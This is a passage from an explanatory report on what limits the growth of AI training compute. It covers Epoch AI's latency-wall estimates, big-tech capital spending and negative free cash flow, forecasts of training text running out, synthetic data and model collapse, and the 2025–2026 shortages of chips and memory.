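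These ranges come from simulations in which the researchers chose low, middle and high values for each input, partly by judgment. They also assumed that some inputs would rise together, because a company that buys more chips will also look for more power.

A developer that lacks power at one site can split a run between several, but the sites have to exchange updates to the model. Epoch considered a fiber-optic loop of 11,000 kilometers linking data centers across the United States. Light would need about 55 milliseconds to go around it, and each update takes two trips. A 300-day run could still include 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The volume of data is a greater problem. Sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single modern network switch would take about five seconds per update, which would limit the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But companies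 can install many switches side by side, and Epoch expected them to cost little compared with the chips.

### The latency wall

Epoch calls the fourth ceiling the *latency wall*. A developer feeds training data to a model in *batches*. The chips process all the examples in a batch at the same time, but they have to adjust the model before starting the next batch. A run therefore takes at least the number of batches multiplied by the shortest time the chips need for each one.

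Within a batch, the model's layers also have to run one after another. The data passes forward through every layer, and then the calculation runs backward to work out the adjustments. Each layer needs four matrix multiplications in a row in each direction, or eight in all. On the Nvidia hardware that Epoch considered, a multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and sharing the result among eight linked chips takes another 9.2. More chips can't reduce these delays. At 13.7 microseconds each, the eight steps take about 110 microseconds per layer for each batch.

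Larger models have more layers and need more data, so the total delay grows. Epoch assumed a delay of 120 microseconds per layer, batches of 60 million tokens and 20 tokens of training data per parameter. A model with 700 trillion parameters would then need 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, or about 230 million batches. A nine-month run leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, enough time for about 850 layers. Epoch estimated that this is the largest model anyone could train in nine months under these assumptions, and that training it would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

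In practice, a run that large would have to split each multiplication across many servers. Communication between servers raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

One can work out from Epoch's assumptions how far improvements would move the wall. The number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters P, and the number of batches grows with P itself. The minimum running time therefore grows with P^(4/3), while compute grows with P². This gives

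largest run ∝ (time available × batch size / delay per layer)^(3/2)

Halving the delay makes the largest possible run 2.8 times as big, and so does doubling the batch size. But beyond a *critical batch size*, extra examples barely improve each adjustment, so the developer uses more compute without finishing sooner. Epoch's final range of 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP allows for the possibility that this critical size grows with the model.

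If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4, it would reach the bottom of that range in late 2031 and the top in 2034. This ceiling is the closest of the four to a hard limit, because signals can't travel faster than light and some steps have to follow others. But it applies to one way of connecting chips and one kind of model. Engineers could raise it by putting more chips in each server, linking servers more directly or designing models with fewer layers. Training runs could also reach the limit earlier, because developers now train models partly on answers that the models write one token at a time, and Epoch did not include the time spent waiting for those answers.

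### Checking the assumptions against later evidence

Epoch's 2025 report, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is slightly more optimistic than the 2024 study. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. With Grok 4 as the baseline, that would be 5 × 10^29 FLOP, two and a half times the 2024 study's combined estimate. Epoch assumed by default that growth would continue, then looked for reasons it might not. The most credible it found were a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

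The 2024 study's assumption that the largest run could use about 26% of all AI chips looks very generous. Epoch reached that figure by supposing that a leading developer might own a third of the chips and devote 80% of its share to training. The 80% follows from the trend of training runs growing fourfold each year. If a company uses as much compute to serve last year's model as it used to train it, and this year's run is four times as large, training takes four-fifths of the total. If runs only doubled each year, training would take two-thirds.

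By Epoch's count in 2025, a single frontier training run used only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity. A run could therefore grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year and training runs four- to fivefold. At those rates, a run would use 26% of all capacity in three to four years, and after that it could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

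Developers may not get that far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of its findings, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. A training run on 26% of global compute would therefore need about as much as the three companies together used for all their training, research and customers. In May 2026, Epoch also found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Chips that serve customers are unavailable for training, so rapid growth in AI use could limit the size of training runs.

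Building time is another weak point. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated the *lead time*, the delay between planning a project and using it, for different levels of investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
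| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they want to see what one generation of models earns before they finance the next, and longer lead times make them wait longer to find out. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With lead times included, Epoch expected one around 2035. The size of the delay is uncertain, and Epoch also mentions eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year.

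Epoch thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, because developers could move compute to training from other uses. A slowdown in construction would therefore affect training compute later than it affected the total stock of compute. Some builders have also been much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished its first Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

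So far, data center construction shows little sign of slowing. Epoch found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in August 2024, which means it more than tripled each year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's has been growing threefold. But spending can rise because chips cost more, and these projects began one to three years earlier, so the figures reflect decisions made in 2024 and 2025 more than the prospects for building the factories and power plants that the runs of 2030 will need.

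### Money as a fifth ceiling

Epoch's 2024 study left open whether anyone would pay for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Its 2025 report estimated that the hardware for the largest models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion. Developing one model would cost only billions, because a company can use the same machines for other work before and after the run. The difficulty is raising the full $200 billion before revenue from the models has repaid it.

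Much of that money comes from a few technology companies that build data centers for themselves and rent them to AI developers. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In January, they planned to spend about $640 billion during the year, and by October they had raised that to between $720 and $740 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because other companies delivered data center capacity late.

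A company can pay for such investments out of its *operating cash flow*, the cash its business brings in. Its *free cash flow* is what remains after capital spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow for these four companies and Oracle. Since 2023, their capital spending had grown about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI called this a simple extrapolation and noted that a different starting date or a seasonal adjustment could shift the projected date by about a quarter.

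The crossing came on schedule. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a survey for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the results:

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When Epoch's trend reached zero | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 | $135–145 billion |
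| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 | $170 billion |

The four companies together spent about $26 billion more than they took in. Epoch estimates that Oracle was already spending more than it took in, so including it would probably make the gap larger. Alphabet and Meta ran out of free cash flow earlier than their trends implied. One quarter may not be representative, though. A European fine of $5.2 billion and a growing inventory of AI chips for sale reduced Alphabet's free cash flow, and Microsoft's would have been lower if its suppliers had delivered on time.

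A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because it pays for a data center at once but counts the cost against profit over many years. All of these companies remained profitable, and demand for what they build was strong. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that cloud revenue doubled in the same quarter in which Alphabet's cash flow was negative. Alphabet's shares still fell 12.6%, the largest one-day drop in its history. AI spending was not the only cause, since Alphabet's profit had also missed expectations, partly because of investment losses.

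Companies have started to cover the gap by borrowing and selling shares. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports that Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter, more than four times its shortfall. The Decoder reports that earlier in the year Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon sold bonds.

If lenders and shareholders refused to keep funding this growth, investment could still grow with operating cash flow, at 23% a year instead of 70%. With a dollar buying twice as much compute every two years, purchases of computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year. Training runs could grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of that computing power, but they would not keep growing fourfold a year for long.

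Forecasters mostly expect funding to continue. According to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026), the five companies' annual capital spending will rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, but their operating cash flow will rise by only about $340 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects capital spending above $1.1 trillion in 2027 and operating cash flow above $900 billion. The companies would need up to $200 billion from other sources, which is less than a fifth of their spending. JPMorgan sees their borrowing as a deliberate choice to use favorable conditions and expects high-grade corporate bonds to supply more than $2.1 trillion for data centers over five years.

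According to 王, S&P Global's ratings agency expects six large builders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Until then, they will depend on outside investors. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would increase 64-fold over those three years.

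## Predictions that training text would run out

In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI predicted that language models would use up the world's high-quality text before 2026. Datasets grew about as fast as they expected, but usable text turned out to be far more plentiful than they had estimated, and in 2024 Epoch moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Developers have also begun to train models on model-written text, which takes more compute but much less human writing. This works best where a program can check the answers. Languages with few speakers and sciences that depend on slow experiments are still short of data.

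### Why larger models need more text

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a model with more parameters or use more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

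Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues tested this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models. They traced part of the problem to the *learning rate*, the size of the adjustments a model makes during training, which developers normally reduce towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule, designed for 130 billion tokens, for every model. Models measured before that point were still making large adjustments, so they looked worse than they would have with a schedule designed for a shorter run. This distorted the team's estimate of how much text a model needs.

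Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss even a perfect model would have, because human writing isn't fully predictable. A larger model reduces only the second term, and more text reduces only the third. The two exponents came out nearly equal, so the best use of extra compute is to increase N and D in the same proportion. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and clearly outperformed it.

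Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter, which became the standard rule. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

compute = 6 × N × D, with D = 20 × N

D = √(20 × compute / 6)

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would need about 41 trillion tokens. The run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch considered feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so developers who quadruple their compute every year need only twice as much text each year.

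A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed the narrow margins of error in the original paper, so the figure of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users therefore train a smaller model on much more text. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter. This practice, called *overtraining*, brings forward the date when text runs out.

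### The forecasts of 2022 and 2024

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of datasets with the amount of text in existence. It projected demand both by extending the past growth of datasets and by applying the Chinchilla rule to a forecast of compute. The largest dataset at the time held about 2 trillion words, and dataset sizes were doubling every 16 months.

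To estimate supply, "Will we run out of data?" counted text as high-quality if it had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, editing or upvotes from readers. It estimated the number of words in digitized books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset. That gave a total of about 9 trillion words, growing 4% to 5% a year. The formula for the time to a ceiling shows demand reaching this stock in ln(4.5) / (0.53 − 0.04), or about three years. The paper's own simulations put the median date in 2024. Lower-quality text, such as ordinary social media posts, would run out between 2030 and 2050.

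In a companion post, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), the researchers called the assumptions behind these dates "unrealistic" because they allowed for no major improvement in how efficiently models use data. The researchers put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%.

In the 2024 edition of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of training text at 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Overtraining by a factor of five would move the date to 2027.

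The estimate of the stock of text rose for two reasons. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than books and papers, and because there are far more web pages, this raised the estimate fivefold. Experiments had also shown that models can usefully be trained on the same text several times, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Together, these changes made the effective stock 10 to 25 times larger but delayed the expected date by only about four years, because demand was growing so fast.

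Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text in the first forecast. The researchers had therefore been roughly right about demand but wrong about how much text was available. Their estimate reflected what developers at the time believed was good enough to train on, just as the lens limit in the 1977 lithography forecast reflected the working practices of its time.

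The 2024 ceiling has not yet been tested this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in late 2024, and Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, including some generated by earlier models. If the largest datasets kept doubling every year, they would reach about 300 trillion tokens in 2028, the median date in the forecast. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their token counts.

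In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS conference that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that compute keeps growing but "we have but one internet", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said it had run out. If he meant the quantity of text, the published numbers don't support him, since the largest known datasets held about a twentieth of Epoch's estimate of the available text. The Decoder suggests he meant the knowledge that models can extract from text, which doesn't grow when someone copies the text. Sutskever expected agents and synthetic data to come next, and developers were already moving in that direction.

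### Larger models and repeated text

A developer who had used all the available text could still make the model larger. In the loss formula, this can shrink the second term towards zero but leaves the third unchanged. The two terms are about equal in a model that follows the Chinchilla rule, so even an infinitely large model would at most halve the part of the loss that training can reduce. With exponents of about 0.3, close to the fitted values, halving it by scaling the model and text together would take ten times as much of each, or 100 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues also arrived at a figure of about 100. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is a little more than three years of progress, but a developer who enlarged only the model would need much more than 100 times the compute to get close to the same reduction.

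Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested how much a model gains from reading the same text again. They trained more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 passes, or *epochs*. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that had read 178 billion different tokens once. The team summarized the value of repeated text in a formula:

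value in fresh tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* came out at about 15.

| Passes through the text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the original |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

By this formula, 78 trillion tokens read 16 times would be worth 820 trillion fresh ones. The model would have to process about 1,250 trillion tokens, so the run would need about 50% more compute than one on 820 trillion fresh tokens. In the formula, repetition can make a stock of text worth at most 16 times its size, but the formula overestimates the value of very heavy repetition. Models that read the same text 44 times got worse partway through training because they began to memorize it.

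More recent work suggests that better training methods can prevent some of this damage. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models repeatedly on 100 million tokens with much stronger *weight decay*, a penalty that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so makes memorizing harder. In a model with 257 million parameters, the loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42. Hiding random words from the model during part of its training helped further, about as much as having 30% more unique text.

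Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues can't capture this, because it has separate terms for model size and the amount of text. The estimate that larger models could substitute for a hundredfold increase in compute relies on that formula, so it may be too high. But Xu and colleagues' experiments used about 150,000 times less text than Llama 3's training did, and nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of the leading models.

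Developers have probably already made most of the gains that better filtering can offer. They discard most of the text they collect from the web, and FineWeb, a public dataset, leaves out about 85%. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filters helped mainly with very noisy datasets. Adding computer code helped more. Its effect was equivalent to having up to twice as much text, even on tests that involved no programming.

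### Images, private text and the price of access

Epoch AI's estimates of how much images and video could add to the data supply have varied. In its June 2024 paper, it concluded that there were too few images and videos to prevent a shortage. In a study later that year, it estimated that they could plausibly triple the available data, and in its 2025 report it suggested an increase of tenfold or more. If the need for data doubles every year, a tripling would delay the shortage by about 1.6 years and a tenfold increase by about 3.3. Epoch AI doubts that images and video do much for reasoning, so both delays could be shorter.

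Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy. Competing companies hold the text, so a single developer is unlikely to get all of it.

A developer could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Villalobos and colleagues considered this uneconomical. Technology companies now spend comparable sums on data centers, but 70 trillion words would be only about a tenth of the text needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

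Some text that developers once collected for free has become harder to get. Fortune (2024) reported that AI companies were signing deals for Reddit posts and news articles. In 2024, the research group Data Provenance Initiative found that websites had, within a year, fully barred AI crawlers from about 5% of C4, a widely used collection of web text. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%.

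Courts have started to decide what text developers may use without permission. In June 2025, a US district judge ruled that copyright law allowed Anthropic to train on books it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 per book. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a stricter one could reduce the amount of text available for training. So far, the effect has been to raise the price of text more than to reduce the supply. Epoch expects the hardware for the largest models of 2030 to cost $200 billion, and the settlement was less than 1% of that, but universities and small companies have far less money for licenses.

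### Synthetic data and model collapse

Text that a model writes for training is called *synthetic data*. Early in 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Models can therefore produce enough synthetic data, but training on it can damage a model.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small Meta language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the output of the first, and continued in this way for several generations. The text became steadily worse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this decline, known as *model collapse*, mainly to a gradual loss of information about the original data.

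When each model trains only on text written by the previous one, rare content disappears first. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every million sentences that people write, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If the model writes a million sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. The successor then can't learn it, and neither can any later model.

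But the experiment replaced human text with model output in every generation, and developers have no reason to do that. In a second version, Shumailov's team kept 10% of the original text, and the damage was minor. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when each generation's output was added to the existing data instead of replacing it.

A simplified calculation shows why adding each generation's output to the training pool causes less error than replacing the pool with it. If each generation adds the same amount of text, the output of generation i makes up 1/i of the pool, so its mistakes shift the next model by about 1/i as much as they would if that model trained on nothing else. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65. If each generation replaces the pool, it adds a full unit of squared error, and the total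 grows without limit.

Researchers still disagree about whether mixing human and synthetic text prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a "robust negative result" by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that collapse persists even in such mixtures. The disagreement is partly over definitions, since researchers use "collapse" for several different problems. Mixing the two kinds of text keeps a model's errors from growing without limit, but the errors can still be larger than if the model had learned from human text alone.

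In one of the collapse scenarios that Bhardwaj and colleagues describe, AI-generated text spoils the stock of human writing. This is less plausible because developers can keep the web pages they collected before such text became common. But they will find it harder to learn about new events and ideas from a web full of machine-written pages.

Generating synthetic data also takes compute. Epoch AI considered a developer who wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor. When the older model reasons step by step, it uses about ten times as much compute per answer, and its answers are about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. The developer can use these answers as training text. Producing enough of them would require about as much compute as the training, doubling the total. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that delays a run of a given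 size by only six months. Epoch called the estimate very speculative, since nobody had shown that the method works for the main training of a leading model.

### Training on checkable answers

Synthetic data is most reliable for tasks where a program can check the output. In *reinforcement learning* on these tasks, a model writes many attempts at a math problem or a piece of code. A program checks the final answer or runs the code, and training then makes the successful approaches more likely. People have to supply the problems and a way to check the model's answers, but they don't have to write the solutions.

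Training a model on text it generates itself greatly reduces the need for human text. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, from which it generated trillions of tokens for its own training. Epoch expects more compute to go into this kind of training, so datasets of human text may grow more slowly even while total compute keeps rising. The 2024 forecast assumed that datasets would keep growing with compute, so this change in methods may keep developers from ever reaching its ceiling of 300 trillion tokens.

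Reinforcement learning still needs ordinary text, since R1 started from a model that had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A model also has to solve a problem occasionally to learn from it, because if every attempt fails, the program has nothing to reward. Epoch points to early evidence that a model's own output may not take it far beyond what it has already learned, though programs, simulators and other tools can supply information it lacks.

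Many valuable tasks have no simple check. Other models can judge essays or research papers, and Epoch notes that judging is often easier than writing. But a model trained on an unreliable judge's scores learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including where the judge is wrong, so adding compute eventually stops improving the result. It is still uncertain whether skill at math and programming carries over to such tasks, and this matters more to whether data scarcity slows AI than the exact size of the internet does.

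### Fields with little data

For most languages, text was already scarce when the first forecasts appeared. Muennighoff and colleagues note that one filtered web collection holds on the order of 100 million tokens for languages such as Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough to train a model with 5 million parameters. Even unlimited repetition of that text would help no more than 1.6 billion tokens of new text, about a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's dataset. A model that has already learned from English needs less text in each new language, but it can't learn local facts or idioms that nobody has written down.

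In the experimental sciences, more compute is an even weaker substitute for data. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on a database of structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory. Epoch AI expects similar models for other kinds of molecules to need similar databases. A program can check code in seconds, but checking a prediction about a new molecule may require an experiment, so the data grows only as fast as laboratories can produce it.

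## Shortages of AI chips and memory

A developer that runs out of text can use extra compute to generate more, but that requires chips. Since 2023, AI companies have repeatedly wanted more chips than manufacturers could deliver. In 2023, manufacturers lacked capacity for a late production step called advanced packaging. By 2026, they were short of memory and processor wafers, and some memory prices had risen more than sevenfold in a year. Even so, the world's AI computing capacity has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, although the amount added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024 than it did in 2023.

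### How an AI chip is made

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures AI chips for Nvidia, Google and most other designers. It prints the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into *logic dies*, the parts of a chip that calculate. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked dies of *DRAM*, the working memory that phones and PCs also use. TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a shared base, a step called *advanced packaging*. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Data centers also need networking chips to connect their processors, and these take up some of the same logic wafers.

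Existing factories can process an order within months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages the chip about eight weeks before. Adding factories takes much longer. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so manufacturers work in nearly dust-free *clean rooms*, which are slow to build. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants to restrict chip sales to China, puts the construction time of a new wafer factory at two to four years or more.

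The slowest of these steps is the binding constraint on output, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains.

### The H100 shortage of 2023

Nvidia began selling the H100 a few months before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Demand soon exceeded supply, and the bottleneck in 2023 was chip packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's quarterly shipments still grew about 13-fold during the shortage, from about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 to 422,000 H100s and closely related H200s in the last quarter of 2023.

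TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but Epoch AI gathered estimates from industry sources:

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |

Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, and quarterly shipments of the H100 and H200 reached about 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024. By early 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis described packaging as "tight but easing". Packaging limits could still delay individual companies. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because Google lacked packaging capacity.

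Older chips stayed expensive even as supply grew. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. The rent would be expected to fall by more than half in three years, because the computation that a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years. The newer B200 also became more expensive, with an index cited by CNAS rising from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to $5.04 in mid-March.

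### Why memory ran short

In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. They could get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but could gain little packaging or high-bandwidth memory by outbidding other buyers.

For a while, memory makers could produce more HBM in factories that had made ordinary DRAM. But HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte. If a company moves 20 of every 100 wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 20% and its total output in gigabytes falls by 13–15%. Each generation of AI chips also carries more HBM than the last, and AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM.

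In the past, manufacturers could greatly increase output by fitting more memory onto each wafer, but progress in density has stalled over the last decade. They now need more factories to increase output, but they cut investment in 2023 and 2024 because they were losing money. In March 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* reported that a lack of clean-room space was severely limiting production.

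### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The market research firm TrendForce tracks *contract prices*, which large buyers negotiate with manufacturers. In October 2025, its *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast increase in DRAM prices for that quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%. CNAS reports that during 2025 some DRAM prices rose by more than 600%, and prices of NAND flash, the memory used for long-term storage, by more than 300%. Increases vary widely by product and type of contract. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) found that some products cost nearly twice as much in early 2026 as a year before, which exceeded the highest scenario analysts had modeled.

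Prices were still rising at the end of 2026, but more slowly. According to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, a Taiwanese news report on TrendForce's research, manufacturers sold more than $192.6 billion of DRAM in the third quarter, 24.5% more than in the second. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter. Long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, and phone and PC makers can barely afford further increases.

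Reports about supply conflict. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over two to three quarters. TrendForce says shipments are still growing, because manufacturers are opening new capacity and moving to more advanced processes. Han's sources may be describing the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements.

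HBM prices have lagged behind because manufacturers set them once a year. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) expects them to rise several-fold in 2027. Even then, ordinary DRAM might earn more per wafer. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) puts the newest HBM at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. The brokerage GF Securities expects ordinary DRAM to peak at $16 per gigabyte that year, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*. On those figures, each gigabyte of HBM would sell for 1.5 to 2.75 times as much as ordinary DRAM but use at least three times as much wafer. AI companies might have to pay still more to stop manufacturers from moving wafers back to ordinary DRAM.

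### Effects on phones, PCs and AI budgets

Consumer electronics companies have passed some of the cost on to their customers. In February 2026, the research firm Gartner forecast that PC prices would rise 17% that year, PC shipments would fall 10.4% and smartphone shipments would fall 8.4%, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. Gartner also expected consumers to keep their PCs 20% longer. Similarly, Meta said it would extend the planned life of some older data centers because it couldn't get new servers fast enough.

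Expensive memory reduces how much compute AI companies gain by spending more. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory would take up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. After paying for memory, they would have $105 left for processors, buildings, power equipment and everything else in 2026, but only $95 in 2027. TrendForce has since forecast that memory prices will level off during 2027, so the 68% may prove too high.

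### How long the memory shortage might last

SK Hynix expects a long memory shortage. In March 2026, Chey Tae-won, chairman of its parent group, said that the industry's wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years. In July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the industry's worst year ever for supply, according to CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027*. He expected demand to exceed the company's capacity even beyond 2030. In October, the company repeated that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

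TrendForce expects relief much sooner. In its main forecast from November 2026, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, DRAM prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. In a scenario that is worse for manufacturers, prices start falling at the end of 2027. Consumers are buying fewer devices, Chinese cloud companies have reduced their orders, and limits on power and a more cautious data center policy could slow construction in the United States. Samsung also expects to start production at its next large plant by 2028, and Micron expects the first output from a new HBM plant in Japan no earlier than that year.

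Digitec's *Trendforce*, an article in a Swiss retailer's magazine, points out that the two sides are partly talking about different things, since TrendForce forecasts the price of ordinary DRAM while the manufacturers mean all memory, including HBM. Supply can also remain short after prices stop rising. But Micron's chief executive said in September that supply would be much tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with falling prices at the start of 2028. Manufacturers benefit when customers expect a shortage, because those customers accept higher prices and longer contracts. TrendForce has no such interest, but its forecast relies on signs of weaker demand that had lasted only about two months.

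### Growth in total capacity and in new sales

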